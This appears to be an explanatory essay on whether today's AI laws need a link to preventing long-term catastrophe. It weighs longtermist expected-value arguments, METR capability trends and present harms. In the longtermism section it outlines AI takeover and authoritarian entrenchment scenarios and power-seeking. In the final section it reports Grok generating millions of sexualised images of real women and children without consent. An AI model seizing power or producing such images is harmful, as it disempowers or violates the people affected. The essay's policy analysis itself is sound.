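# Does the Case for AI Regulation Today Depend on Preventing a Long-Term Catastrophe?

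## What the question asks and three grounds for an AI law

AI regulation consists of the binding rules that governments place on the development, sale and use of artificial intelligence. Some rules deal with familiar wrongs, such as fraud or discrimination in hiring. Others deal with catastrophes that have never happened, in which a highly capable AI system, or people using one, would kill most of humanity or permanently take power from it. Supporters of strict AI laws often argue that passing them now lowers the chance of such a catastrophe. Critics answer that nobody can show how a law passed this year would prevent a disaster in a later decade. Neither side addresses whether the law needs that link to be justified.

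The question concerns present AI laws, meaning binding rules that a government adopts now or in the next few years, whatever harm they target. There are two main types. Use-based laws govern what people use AI for, such as hiring, credit or policing. Frontier-model laws govern the companies that develop the most capable general models, whatever their customers do with them. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a frontier-model bill in 2024. According to *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), he cited the burden on the state's AI companies and the possible harm to innovation.

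### Two meanings of "near-term"

"Near-term AI regulation" can mean rules that a legislature adopts soon or rules that target harms AI already causes. A law passed next year to stop AI models from helping anyone build a pathogen is near-term by its date, though the harm lies ahead. A law against biased credit scoring passed in 2040 would be near-term only by its target. If the phrase refers to targets, the case for near-term regulation doesn't depend on a future catastrophe, almost by definition. If it refers to dates, the question is open, and that is the sense used in the rest of the discussion.

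*Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (Prunkl and Whittlestone, 2020) found that writers on AI ethics used "near-term" and "long-term" for at least four different things: how advanced the AI systems are, how far off their effects lie, how certain those effects are, and how extreme they are. These vary separately. Today's algorithms might entrench an inequality that lasts for generations, which would be a long-term effect of a near-term capability. Prunkl and Whittlestone also describe a dispute that went wrong because of this confusion. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni argued against the philosopher Nick Bostrom's warnings about superhuman AI by citing a survey in which experts did not expect such systems soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's argument did not assume they would arrive soon.

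Some scholars worry that the labels "near-term" and "long-term" do practical damage. *Bridging the Gap* (2021) warned that a perceived split between the two camps in AI policy could become a self-fulfilling prophecy. After the journal *Nature* urged people to stop discussing an AI doomsday while AI posed risks today, the philosopher Huw Price responded in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) that responsible regulation has to deal with both kinds of risk, partly because decisions made now constrain later ones. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* found little support for the fear that talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms, since attention to immediate concerns had held steady or grown alongside such talk. This evidence doesn't show whether legislators with limited time have ever traded one kind of bill for another.

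*What Is AI Safety?* (2025) goes further and argues that the field of AI safety should not draw a sharp line between catastrophic harms and other harms. That may be right for organising research, but a person judging a law still has to separate the harms, because showing that a law prevents discrimination requires very different evidence from showing that it prevents extinction.

### The three grounds

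The simplest ground for an AI law, which this report calls the present-harm ground, is that the law prevents present harms. For example, a legislature might require employers to test hiring software for bias against women. If the tests work and prevent enough discrimination to justify their cost, the case for the law is complete, and someone who thinks AI catastrophe is a fantasy can accept all of it.

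The living-people ground is that a law protects people now alive from a catastrophe. It holds only if the law would help prevent the catastrophe, but it requires no unusual moral view, since nearly everyone agrees that the deaths of billions of living people would be terrible. Shulman and Thornley argue in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that the threat to people now alive justifies far more government action than there is today, even for someone who gives future generations no weight.

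The far-future ground is that a law protects the people who might live after the time of a possible catastrophe, perhaps over millions of years. It requires both the causal link and the moral premise of longtermism, the view that positively influencing the long-term future is a key moral priority. A more demanding version, strong longtermism, holds that effects on the far future are the most important feature of our actions. In *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) suggest that the far future starts about 100 years after a decision, and remark that pundits who take the "long-term" view usually mean five or ten years.

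The living-people ground and the far-future ground also involve somewhat different disasters. An existential catastrophe destroys humanity's long-term potential, whether by extinction or by permanent collapse or subjugation. A global catastrophe, as Shulman and Thornley define it, kills at least 5 billion people, whether or not humanity recovers. The philosopher Toby Ord, for example, puts the chance of a full-scale nuclear war in the next hundred years at about 5%, and the chance of an existential catastrophe from nuclear war at about 1 in 1,000. On these estimates, humanity would eventually recover from most such wars, but the recovery would not help the people killed in them. If an AI system took permanent control of humanity without killing many people, that would be an existential catastrophe but not a global one, and the people alive at the time would still have strong reason to want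 protection from it.

A single law can rest on more than one of these grounds:

- The hiring law rests on present harm. It might also reduce catastrophic risk indirectly, if unfair or unreliable AI systems weaken the institutions that a society relies on in a crisis.
- A law that makes developers test whether their models help with cyberattacks could rest mainly on the living-people ground, if the feared attack would bring down power and food supplies across the world. The same tests would also catch models that help with ordinary extortion.
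- A law that requires developers to keep the ability to shut down their most capable systems might appeal to a longtermist as a guard against permanent subjugation. It would protect living people from the same fate, and it would help an operator whose system had begun deleting customers' files.

It is hard to think of an AI law that rests on the far-future ground alone, because nearly anything that would end humanity's future would also harm the people alive at the time. Shulman and Thornley's clearest example of a good with little benefit for the living is a refuge built to help civilisation recover after a disaster, which is not specific to AI.

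That a law can rest on several grounds does not settle which of them it depends on. Simple accounting helps here. Let *P* be the value of the present harms that a law prevents, *L* the value to living people of any cut in catastrophic risk, *F* the value of that cut to later generations, and *C* the law's cost. The law is worth having if

*P* + *L* + *F* > *C*.

If *P* alone exceeds *C*, the case for the law does not depend on preventing a catastrophe. If *P* falls short but *P* + *L* exceeds *C*, the case depends on preventing a catastrophe but not on longtermism. If *P* + *L* also falls short, the case depends on both. Suppose a law costs $10 billion and prevents $4 billion of fraud and injury. Its supporters have to show that the reduction in catastrophic risk is worth more than $6 billion, which they may or may not be able to do by counting only people alive today.

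The answer can differ between provisions of the same law. A duty to publish test results may prevent enough present harm to justify its burden, while a licensing scheme in the same statute may be justified only if it also helps prevent a catastrophe. *L* and *F* can also be negative. A law that made catastrophe more likely could be a bad law even if it greatly reduced fraud, which is a reason to examine its effect on catastrophic risk even when the case for it never relied on that effect. Some people would reject weighing benefits against burdens for some AI harms, because they think a person has a right not to face discrimination by a machine, whatever the balance. That right is still a ground based on present harm, so it doesn't depend on preventing a catastrophe.

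### What counts as a causal link

A law is causally linked to preventing a catastrophe if it makes the catastrophe less likely. Its counterfactual effect on the risk is the difference between the chance of the catastrophe if the law passes and the chance if it does not. If developers would have done what the law requires anyway, that difference is zero, however sensible the requirement. The relevant chances are those that people can reasonably assign given what they know when they decide. Greaves and MacAskill likewise judge options by their prospects at the time of decision, not by how things turn out.

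A link of this sort can be very small and still matter. If a law lowered the chance of a global catastrophe from, say, 2% to 1.99% (invented figures), the difference would be 1 in 10,000. Since a global catastrophe kills at least 5 billion people, the law would prevent at least 500,000 deaths in expectation, meaning on average across possible outcomes. Nobody could identify the people it saved, just as nobody can identify the people saved by a lower speed limit on a single road. But road crashes are frequent enough for the effect of many such limits to appear in the statistics. A global catastrophe has never happened, so the evidence for a link has to come from the steps between the law and the catastrophe.

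The link can also be indirect. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that the social and political effects of existing AI systems could magnify other existential risks, even if no AI system gets out of control. A risk factor makes a catastrophe more likely without directly causing it. If the argument is right, a use-based law could reduce catastrophic risk even if its drafters never considered catastrophe. The paper proposes mechanisms but leaves estimates of their likelihood to later work, so it supports the claim that such links are possible but does not show how large they are.

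The value of a law against a risk depends on how much the law reduces the risk, not just on how large the risk is. Price defends the principle that the more disastrous a failure would be, the more improbable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. His example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 after managers overruled engineers who had warned about its seals. NASA's management said its target was 1 catastrophic failure in 100,000 launches, while engineers surveyed by the physicist Richard Feynman put the risk nearer 1 in 100. NASA still had to decide whether to launch despite that disagreement, and Price thinks the same holds for AI. This is a good argument for taking the risk seriously, but it does not show that any particular law reduces it. A 10% risk gives no support to a law that leaves it at 10%, whereas a 1% risk gives some support to a law that cuts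 it to 0.9%.

### Why "long-term" no longer means "distant"

When Prunkl and Whittlestone surveyed the field in 2020, the issues people called long-term tended to be ones they expected far in the future. Many people who fear catastrophe now expect the dangerous systems within years. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz is among those with earlier forecasts. He wrote in November, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement possibly less than a year away. At that point, AI systems would build better AI systems with little human help. Mowshowitz thinks this would probably kill everyone, but allows that the estimates could be wrong or that progress could meet a bottleneck.

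Much of the evidence behind such expectations comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Its best-known measure is the time horizon, described in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR gives a model a large set of tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long skilled people take to do the same tasks. It then fits a curve that predicts the model's success rate from task length, measured in human working time. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts success half the time.

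In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models were quickly getting better at skills that matter for AI research, and that these skills were becoming harder to measure. METR had warned in May that its time-horizon measurements above 16 hours were unreliable, and the November update added tasks that take people far longer. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's original plot showed time horizons doubling every four months, or growing eightfold in a year, and the update found some capabilities still growing exponentially. In January, METR (2026) had described a slower longer-run trend of one doubling every six or seven months.

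The doubling rate seems more reliable than the horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), a pseudonymous analyst, reworked the data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* to allow for uncertainty in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. It is less clear how much the trend shows about ordinary work, because the tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, which most jobs do not. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared extrapolations of METR's trend with data from inside two AI companies. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's own figure and 41 times as long as Google's. AI models also lag in judgment. Newsroom America reports that models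 designed evaluations for METR's staff, who considered none of them useful, although the newest models had risen from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" within a year.

Time horizons measure capability, not danger. A weaker model in the wrong hands may be more dangerous than a well-guarded model with a very long horizon that does what its users want. The trend in time horizons also doesn't show whether a law would help. It matters to the three grounds because it affects estimates of when dangerous systems could arrive. If systems capable of causing a catastrophe could arrive within a few years, or even a few decades, most of the people they threaten are already alive, and the living-people ground covers them. Short timelines therefore make the case for a law less dependent on longtermism but no less dependent on the causal link, and they give a law less time to take effect.

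Anyone testing the defence of a particular law can start by asking what longtermists claim for it, and how much of the case still holds if the distant future is left out. They can then work out how the law could prevent a catastrophe, what it requires, and whether developers behave differently because of it. Next, they can ask how long the law will last, what would be lost by waiting, and how it could fail or make things worse. An estimate of its effect on the risk comes last because it draws on all the other answers.

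## How longtermists justify a present law by its effect on the distant future

Longtermists justify an AI law by the value to later generations of reducing catastrophic risk. They argue that this value can outweigh almost any burden the law imposes today. Their argument builds on a 1984 thought experiment in which the philosopher Derek Parfit compared a war that kills 99% of humanity with a war that kills everyone. He judged the second many times worse, because it would also prevent all the lives that might have followed. According to the philosopher David Thorstad, who criticises the argument in *High risk, low reward* (2023), Bostrom and Ord concluded from Parfit's comparison that reducing existential risk matters far more than tackling problems such as poverty.

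### The argument step by step

Greaves and MacAskill give a detailed version of the argument. Reduced to its essentials, it has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A benefit to a future person counts for as much as the same benefit to a person alive today.
2. The number of future people may be enormous.
3. Some things people can do now change the chance that future people will exist, or how well they will live.
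4. Therefore, even a tiny cut in existential risk can be worth more than a large benefit to people alive today.

The first premise rules out pure time preference, the practice of giving a benefit less weight merely because it comes later. If the catastrophe is extinction, the argument also assumes that a future full of happy people is better than an empty one. Some philosophers disagree because they think an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for somebody, and people who never exist cannot lose anything.

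Greaves and MacAskill support the second premise with rough scenarios for the number of future people. If humanity stays on Earth for another million years, with 10 billion lives per century, about 100 trillion people (10¹⁴) are still to come. If it spreads through the Solar System, the figure is 10²⁷, and if it settles the Milky Way, 10³⁶. Since an average over such scenarios depends mostly on the largest, they take 10²⁴ as their main estimate of the expected number of future people. They also test a low estimate of 10¹⁸, which requires only a one-in-a-billion chance of settling the Solar System, and a restricted estimate of 10¹⁴, which gives no weight to space settlement or conscious machines.

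The conclusion comes from multiplying a probability by the value at stake. If a law lowers the chance of extinction by *d*, and the future is worth *V*, then

*F* = *d* × *V*.

Suppose a law costs $10 billion and lowers the chance of extinction this century by one in a million (invented figures). Greaves and MacAskill's benchmark for near-term good is distributing malaria bednets, which saves a life for about $4,000. At that price, $10 billion would save 2.5 million lives. The table shows how many future lives the law would add in expectation, and how small its effect on the risk could be before bednets became the better use of the money.

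| Expected future people | Lives added by a one-in-a-million cut | Smallest cut that matches bednets |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁴ (restricted) | 100 million | 1 in 40 million |
| 10¹⁸ (low) | 1 trillion | 1 in 400 billion |
| 10²⁴ (main) | 1 quintillion | 1 in 400 quadrillion |

The same cut would save about 8,000 of the people alive today, at $1.25 million each. Even on the restricted estimate, more than 99.9% of the law's benefit in lives would go to people who do not yet exist. *The moral case for long-term thinking* (MacAskill, Greaves and Thornley, 2021) concludes that people are morally required to make such efforts because the benefits are large and the personal sacrifices comparatively small, though critics charge that this would require too much of the living.

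### Why AI is the lever

Most of what people do today will make no predictable difference in a thousand years. If that were true of everything people do, the third premise would be false. Greaves and MacAskill call this the washing-out hypothesis, and they accept it for many decisions. But they argue that some conditions, which they call persistent states, last for an extremely long time once the world enters them. Extinction is the clearest example, since humanity would almost certainly not evolve again. Survival is also persistent, provided that humanity has a long future ahead of it. An act that moves the world from one persistent state to another can therefore matter for as long as the new state lasts.

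Greaves and MacAskill think advanced AI could produce persistent states in two ways. In a takeover, an AI system far more capable than humans seeks resources and protection from interference, and so eliminates or permanently suppresses humanity. In what they call entrenchment, an authoritarian government gets such a system first, uses it to dominate the world, and eventually hands power to an AI successor built to share the ruler's goals. Human regimes decay partly because rulers die and subjects rebel, but an AI ruler could copy itself indefinitely and watch everyone, so its rule might last as long as civilisation.

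The possibility of lock-in makes the case for AI work depend less on disputed views in population ethics. Extinction would leave the future empty, whereas a locked-in regime might govern an enormous number of people. Preventing such a regime would make their lives better, which is valuable even if creating extra happy people is not.

The most favourable estimates are also for AI. Greaves and MacAskill assume at least a 0.1% chance of an AI catastrophe over the coming century, and assume that $1 billion of carefully targeted spending would remove at least a hundredth of that risk. Together, these assumptions mean that the spending lowers the chance of catastrophe by 0.001 percentage points, or 1 in 100,000. On the restricted estimate, which excludes space settlement and digital minds, each $100 then does as much good as saving 100 lives. The same $100 saves 0.025 lives if spent on bednets.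 It adds 0.02 lives if spent on strengthening health systems against pandemics, and 0.00003 if spent on detecting the remaining large asteroids. Only the AI example beats bednets on this estimate, and it has the least evidence behind it. The asteroid figures draw on a survey of the sky, while Greaves and MacAskill concede that no hard quantitative evidence exists for AI safety work.

The takeover scenario also assumes that many AI systems would seek power. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, accepts that power is useful for many goals but denies that this shows much about how far an AI system would go to get it. Money is useful for most of his own goals, but he still would not rob a bank. A prediction of catastrophe requires showing that AI systems would pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity, and Thorstad argues that neither the informal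 arguments nor the best-known mathematical ones do so. Part of his evidence is weak. He asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, and it refused on moral grounds, but a good answer in conversation does not show how an AI system would act when pursuing a goal. His demand for an argument about how far AI systems would go is harder to dismiss. It has less force against the entrenchment scenario, in which a human ruler already wants power.

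### Events that could cancel the effect

Preventing one catastrophe secures humanity's survival only until something else ends it. If a law prevented an AI catastrophe in 2040 and an engineered plague wiped out humanity in 2300, the law would have gained 260 years, not a million. Its effect would also end if, without the law, humanity would have died out and another intelligent species would later have taken its place, because from then on the world would contain a civilisation with or without the law. In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, Tarsney models such events to see how common they could be before they defeated the case for longtermism.

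Tarsney compares two ways to spend $1 million. Public health programmes would produce about 10,000 years of healthy life. Work on existential risk would raise the chance that humanity survives the next thousand years by *p*, and Tarsney counts only the benefits that come after those thousand years. If cancelling events arrive at an average rate of *k* per year, the chance that none has happened after *t* years is *e*^(−*kt*). To calculate the value of the work, Tarsney multiplies the value of civilisation in each later year by *e*^(−*kt*), adds the results, and multiplies the total by *p*.

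Tarsney chooses a deliberately low figure for *p*. He assumes that if humanity spent a thousand years devoting all its labour to survival, it could raise its chances by one percentage point. A sum of $1 million buys about two trillionths of that labour, which makes *p* about 1 in 50 trillion. He then runs the model with two futures.

In the steady-state version, humanity never leaves the Solar System and goes on producing about 6 billion years of healthy life every year, or 600,000 times what the health programmes would achieve. Because the annual value is constant, the total is roughly that value divided by *k*. The work on existential risk therefore does more good than the health programmes only if *k* is below 600,000 times *p*, which is 0.000000012 per year, or one cancelling event in about 83 million years. Tarsney thinks the evolution of other intelligent species could alone exceed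 that rate. With more favourable inputs, a *p* of 1 in 10 billion and a civilisation 100 times as valuable, the threshold rises to 0.006 per year, or one event in about 170 years.

In the cubic-growth version, humanity starts to settle other stars in a thousand years and expands in every direction at a tenth of the speed of light, so the volume it occupies and its population grow with the cube of time. Tarsney assumes that an average star supports 300 million people. The work on existential risk is then worth more than the health programmes if *k* is below about 0.000135 per year, or one event in roughly 7,400 years. Its relative value rises steeply as the rate falls, from about three times that of the health programmes at one event in 10,000 years to about 33,000 times at one event in 100,000 years.

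The invented law from the table can go into the same model. Its $10 billion cost buys a one-in-a-million cut in risk, or 1 in 10 billion for each $1 million, which matches Tarsney's more favourable figure for *p*. Suppose humanity stays on Earth at its present size, and the law raises its chance of surviving the next thousand years by the same amount. The law then beats the health programmes if cancelling events happen less often than about once every 17,000 years. The actual rate is unknown, and Tarsney is fairly confident only that it is below 1 in 100 per year.

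How quickly a law's effects fade also depends on what the law changes. Tarsney suspects that the effects of reforming institutions or values fade faster than those of reducing extinction risk, because later generations can undo a reform or would have made it anyway. An AI law is an institutional reform, so a longtermist has to say which of its effects should last. The benefit of helping humanity get through a dangerous period can outlast the law, but if the benefit depends on the rules staying in force, the longtermist needs evidence on how long laws survive.

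### Why a dangerous future is worth less

Longtermists often support their case with high estimates of the danger. Ord, for instance, puts the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six. In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad shows that under simple assumptions, a greater danger does not make reducing it more valuable, although it seems natural that it would.

Suppose each century of human existence has the value *v*, and humanity faces the same risk of extinction, *r*, in every century. The chance of surviving this century is 1 − *r*, the chance of surviving this one and the next is (1 − *r*)², and so on. The expected value of the future is

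*v*[(1 − *r*) + (1 − *r*)² + (1 − *r*)³ + …] = *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*.

Now suppose a law cuts this century's risk by a fraction *f*, from *r* to (1 − *f*)*r*, and leaves later risks alone. The chance of surviving this century rises to 1 − *r* + *fr*. Anyone who survives it has secured one century worth *v*, plus a future worth *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*, which together come to *v*/*r*. With the law, the expected value is therefore (1 − *r* + *fr*)*v*/*r*. Subtracting the value without the law leaves

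*fr* × *v*/*r* = *fv*.

The gain from the law does not depend on *r*. When *r* is higher, the law removes more danger, but the future it protects is shorter, and the two effects cancel. With a risk of 20% per century, the future is worth 4*v*, and halving this century's risk to 10% raises that to 4.5*v*, a gain of half a century's value. With a risk of 2%, the future is worth 49*v*, and halving this century's risk raises that to 49.5*v*, the same gain. Even a law that removed all of this century's risk would add only *v*.

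If a law cuts the risk by a fixed number of percentage points instead of a fixed fraction, pessimism about the risk makes the law less valuable. Cutting the risk by one point is worth 0.5*v* when the starting risk is 2%, but only 0.05*v* when it is 20%. With 10 billion lives per century and a constant risk of 20%, the invented law's one-in-a-million cut adds about 50,000 lives, compared with 100 million in the restricted estimate. The restricted estimate is larger because 10¹⁴ future people, at 10 billion per century, means an expected future of 10,000 centuries, whereas a 20% risk in every century means an expected future of only four.

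Thorstad tests whether the argument works under more generous assumptions. If the value of a century grows in proportion to the time elapsed, a 10% cut in a 20% risk gains 0.5*v* instead of 0.1*v*. If value grows with the square of time, the gain is 4.5*v*, and with the cube, about 60*v*. With no growth in value, a law that cut the risk by 10% in every future century would gain only about 0.56*v*, so permanence alone would not make a modest law astronomically valuable.

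Longtermists reply that the risk won't stay high. According to the "time of perils" hypothesis, associated with the astronomer Carl Sagan, humanity has acquired the means to destroy itself before learning to control them, but will be much safer if it survives the next few centuries. Thorstad agrees that this could restore the argument if the dangerous period is short and the later risk very low. If the risk is 20% per century for two centuries and 0.1% per century after that, cutting this century's risk by 10% is worth 16*v*. If the later risk is 0.01%, the same cut is worth 160*v*. But if the dangerous period lasts 20 centuries instead of two, that value falls from 160*v* to 3*v*, because humanity would probably not survive the period anyway.

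Thorstad doubts that the risk will fall so far or so fast. Sagan and Ord hope humanity will grow wiser, but neither explains how greater wisdom would reduce the risk by the enormous factor required. Settling other planets would protect against asteroids, but most of Ord's estimate comes from human-made dangers such as engineered diseases and AI, which could follow people into space. Leopold Aschenbrenner uses an economic model to predict that richer societies will spend more on safety until the risk becomes very small, but in his model the danger comes from consumption, while most pessimists blame technology. Thorstad sets aside the further suggestion that advanced AI could itself end the dangerous period by managing every other risk. This may be the most important version of the reply for AI law, because the arrival of such systems would decide whether the rest of the future is safe, but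 it assumes a great deal about what they could do.

A longtermist doesn't have to be sure that the risk will fall. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad on a forum for effective altruists, quotes the philosopher Nick Beckstead's view that it would be overconfident to assign either a very high or a very low probability to humanity surviving for a billion years. On Thorstad's own figures, someone who gives the 160*v* case a 1% chance, and otherwise expects constant risk, should value the 10% cut at about 1.7*v*, or 17 times the constant-risk figure. I find it hard to see how anyone could justify a probability far below 1%. The derivation therefore refutes the claim that a high present risk is enough to make an AI law astronomically valuable, but people who think a safer era is a real possibility can still make the longtermist argument.

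### Tiny probabilities of huge outcomes

Relying on unlikely but enormous futures can also justify gambles that have almost no chance of success. Greaves and MacAskill give the example of choosing between saving 1,000 people for certain and taking a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quintillion. The gamble saves 1,000 times as many lives on average, but anyone who takes it will almost certainly save no one and let the 1,000 die. Philosophers call the willingness to accept such gambles fanaticism. Greaves and MacAskill regard it as one of the most plausible ways their argument might fail.

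Tarsney's results show how much the case for work on existential risk can depend on tiny probabilities. Suppose someone gives cubic growth a one-in-a-thousand chance and, if it happens, gives a one-in-a-thousand chance to there being no more than one cancelling event in a million years. The work on existential risk is then already worth about 47 times as much as the health programmes. Adding a one-in-a-million chance that future civilisations fill the space around stars with computers running happy minds raises the figure into the billions. The advantage could then depend on a combination of events with a probability of 10⁻¹⁸ or less. An anonymous reviewer of the paper suggested probabilities as low as 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ for some of the assumptions, which would wipe out the advantage they provide. Tarsney thinks that is overconfident but admits that the evidence doesn't settle it.

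The first of two main replies is that the alternatives are also unattractive. In one thought experiment, each gamble in a series has a slightly lower chance of winning than the one before but a vastly larger prize. Each step looks like an improvement, but the series ends at a minuscule chance of an astronomical prize. Someone who prefers the first gamble to the last has to say that at some step, no increase in the prize could make up for a slightly lower chance of winning.

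The other reply to the fanaticism objection is that the probabilities in public policy are not so small. Wearing a seat belt on a 500-mile drive isn't considered fanatical, though the risk of death is only about one in a million. Greaves and MacAskill estimate that $1 billion of AI spending has a 1-in-100,000 chance of averting a catastrophe, which is ten times the risk of that drive. This reply is stronger for governments than for individuals, since a donor who gives $10,000 might change the odds by only one in billions. It also depends on the estimate being roughly right. If a law changed the risk by only one in a trillion, the objection would still apply, even though a legislature had passed it.

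Whether this argument is fanatical depends on the assumed size of the future as well as the effect of the law. A longtermist who relies on the restricted estimate of 10¹⁴ people does not have to assume that humanity will settle other galaxies or that digital minds will exist, and the case for a law that cuts the risk by 1 in 100,000 would not be fanatical by most people's standards. A longtermist who claims that a law is worthwhile whatever it costs, because 10²⁴ lives are at stake, is much more exposed to the charge of fanaticism.

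### The dispute over discounting

Governments usually discount future costs and benefits, giving them less weight the later they arrive. In *The longtermist fear of a future malevolent superintelligence is hindering our progress* (2024), the Brussels think tank CEPS objects that longtermists refuse to do this, in effect setting the discount rate at zero. It says they also ignore the chance that a future impact never happens, and leave policymakers unable to weigh survival against goals such as education or healthy ecosystems.

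The complaint conflates several reasons for discounting. One is that money can earn a return, so a euro today can buy more than a euro next year. That is a good reason to compare spending now with investing for later, and Greaves and MacAskill discuss a fund that would save money for future generations. But the return on money doesn't imply that a future person's life is worth less. Another reason is uncertainty, which longtermists take into account by multiplying every benefit by its probability. Tarsney's *e*^(−*kt*) has the same mathematical form as a discount rate, and Thorstad's *r* has a similar effect. Greaves and MacAskill reject only pure time preference outright.

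The longtermist argument depends heavily on rejecting pure time preference. At a rate of 1% per year, a death 500 years from now counts for less than a hundredth of a death today, and an endless future of constant value is worth only about as much as a hundred years without discounting. Greaves and MacAskill acknowledge that even a modest positive rate would defeat their argument. They say moral philosophers almost universally favour a rate of zero, but economists are more divided. In one survey of academic economists who specialise in discounting, 38% agreed with a zero rate. The usual defence of a zero rate is that when suffering happens, like where it happens, does not seem to change how much it matters. I think this defence succeeds against CEPS's version of the objection, which gives practical reasons for discounting but no reason to care less about people because they live later.

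CEPS has a stronger argument about uncertainty. Thorstad's model shows that later catastrophes, if likely enough, reduce the value of the far future even without any pure time preference. CEPS is also right that a law can affect more than one risk. It suggests that AI could help people monitor infectious diseases and cut carbon emissions, so a rule that slowed AI development might raise other dangers to humanity. A consistent longtermist has to subtract those effects from *d*, and has no reason to consider only the risk of a hostile superintelligence.

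### The probability that no law has yet earned

All these disputes concern *V*, the value of the future, or how to combine it with a small probability, and none establishes *d*, the difference that a particular law makes. Greaves and MacAskill's figure, that $1 billion would avert 1% of AI catastrophes, is a judgement about carefully targeted spending on safety research and policy work and is not derived from the record of any statute. They also show how much the result depends on this figure. With 10¹⁴ future people, a 0.001% chance of catastrophe, and spending that removes only 0.001% of that chance, $100 would save 0.001 lives, far fewer than the same amount spent on bednets would save. They call that combination of figures unreasonable.

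A legislature usually has to vote on the bill in front of it, not choose the best use of $1 billion. Greaves and MacAskill try to show that at least one option open to society has enormous expected value for the far future, which could be true even if most AI bills have no such value. Greaves and Tarsney (2023) observe in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism* that the standard case for longtermism covers a small set of risks and a small set of choices. Greaves and MacAskill call it possible, but far from obvious, that the far future also matters most in policy decisions within a narrow field. Schmidt and Barrett (2023), in *Longtermist Political Philosophy*, think the standard case may be more robust for institutions than for individuals. Even if they are right, judging a law by its very long-term effects requires a way to estimate those effects.

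If the invented law raised the risk by one in a million instead of lowering it, the expected loss under the restricted estimate would be 100 million lives. Some philosophers doubt that anyone can tell whether such effects will be good or bad. A longtermist who supports a particular bill therefore needs evidence of what it would make developers do differently and how that would prevent a catastrophe, just as someone who cares only about the living does.

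## Whether AI laws can be justified without appeal to the distant future

Some AI laws can be justified without appealing to the distant future or to a catastrophe, because AI products already injure people in ways that a legislature can observe and often count.

### Laws that need no catastrophe

In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, to alter photographs of real women and children so that they appeared in bikinis, without clothes or in sexual poses. Grok's account posted the results publicly. *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) estimates that it shared at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British nonprofit, estimated that Grok generated about 3 million sexualised images in total over 11 days, including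 about 23,000 of children. According to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*, the center extrapolated from a random sample of 20,000 of the 4.6 million images that Grok made in that period.

The figure for children implies only about 100 such images in the sample, so chance alone could make it wrong by a fifth in either direction. The news agency AFP also noted that the center did not say how many images lacked the consent of the people in them. A law against undressing people without their consent would not cover images made with consent, though consent is no defence for sexualised images of children. X restricted the feature on 14 January, but Engadget reported that the separate Grok app was still undressing real people. The company was evidently able to stop the harm, and a binding rule could have required it to do so sooner and in both products.

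Chatbots that talk to children are a second example. McQue (2026), in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws*, reported that US states were trying to regulate them while technology companies sought wording to exempt some of their main products. The story features a Colorado mother whose daughter started using AI chatbots at 13 and died by suicide within a year. Other families have sued. CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* covers a mother's claim that the design of OpenAI's chatbot led to her daughter's death, and in October Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents plaintiffs, announced three more suits against OpenAI, one over the death of a 15-year-old. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *It’s Time for Accountability* (2026) argues that a statutory duty of care should replace the companies' voluntary commitments. The lawsuits contain only allegations,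 and a death that follows chatbot use may have had other causes.

Even so, we can work out how many deaths a chatbot law would have to prevent to justify its cost. American agencies assess safety rules using the value of a statistical life, the dollar amount assigned to preventing one death by slightly reducing many people's risk. The Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021 was $11.8 million. At that value, a chatbot law that cost $118 million a year would justify its cost by preventing ten deaths a year, even without counting its other benefits. Researchers could test whether the law prevented that many deaths by comparing states that passed it with states that did not.

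The case for most AI laws would be just as strong if no AI system could ever threaten humanity. In March 2025, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden complained in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that existing rules, including the European Union's AI Act and American state laws on deepfakes, dealt piecemeal with matters such as consumer safety, discrimination and privacy, and that none squarely addressed extinction. They regard this gap as a failure, but it also shows that legislatures had found enough reason to regulate AI without mentioning human extinction.

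Present harms justify only the laws needed to address them. The Grok images, for example, are a reason to control image generators and punish people who misuse them, but not to license the training of every large model.

### AlgorithmWatch's case for starting with rights

AlgorithmWatch, a nonprofit that investigates how automated systems affect people, thinks AI policy should concentrate on harms like these. Its position paper *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025) accepts that AI carries long-term risks, but objects to a debate centred on artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical system with general cognitive abilities.

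Loi and colleagues object partly that forecasts of AGI turn into assumptions. Once policymakers take its arrival for granted, they ask how to align it with human values and stop asking whether it should be built, by whom and under what constraints. Loi and colleagues also distrust the probabilities. An estimate of the chance of human-level AI by 2030 comes from polling researchers about something that has never happened, rather than from repeated trials, as with a coin toss. Multiplying such guesses by an almost endless future favours whatever is easy to count, though it looks neutral because everyone agrees that extinction would be bad. On a rights-based view, a benefit to someone else cannot simply cancel a violation of a person's basic rights.

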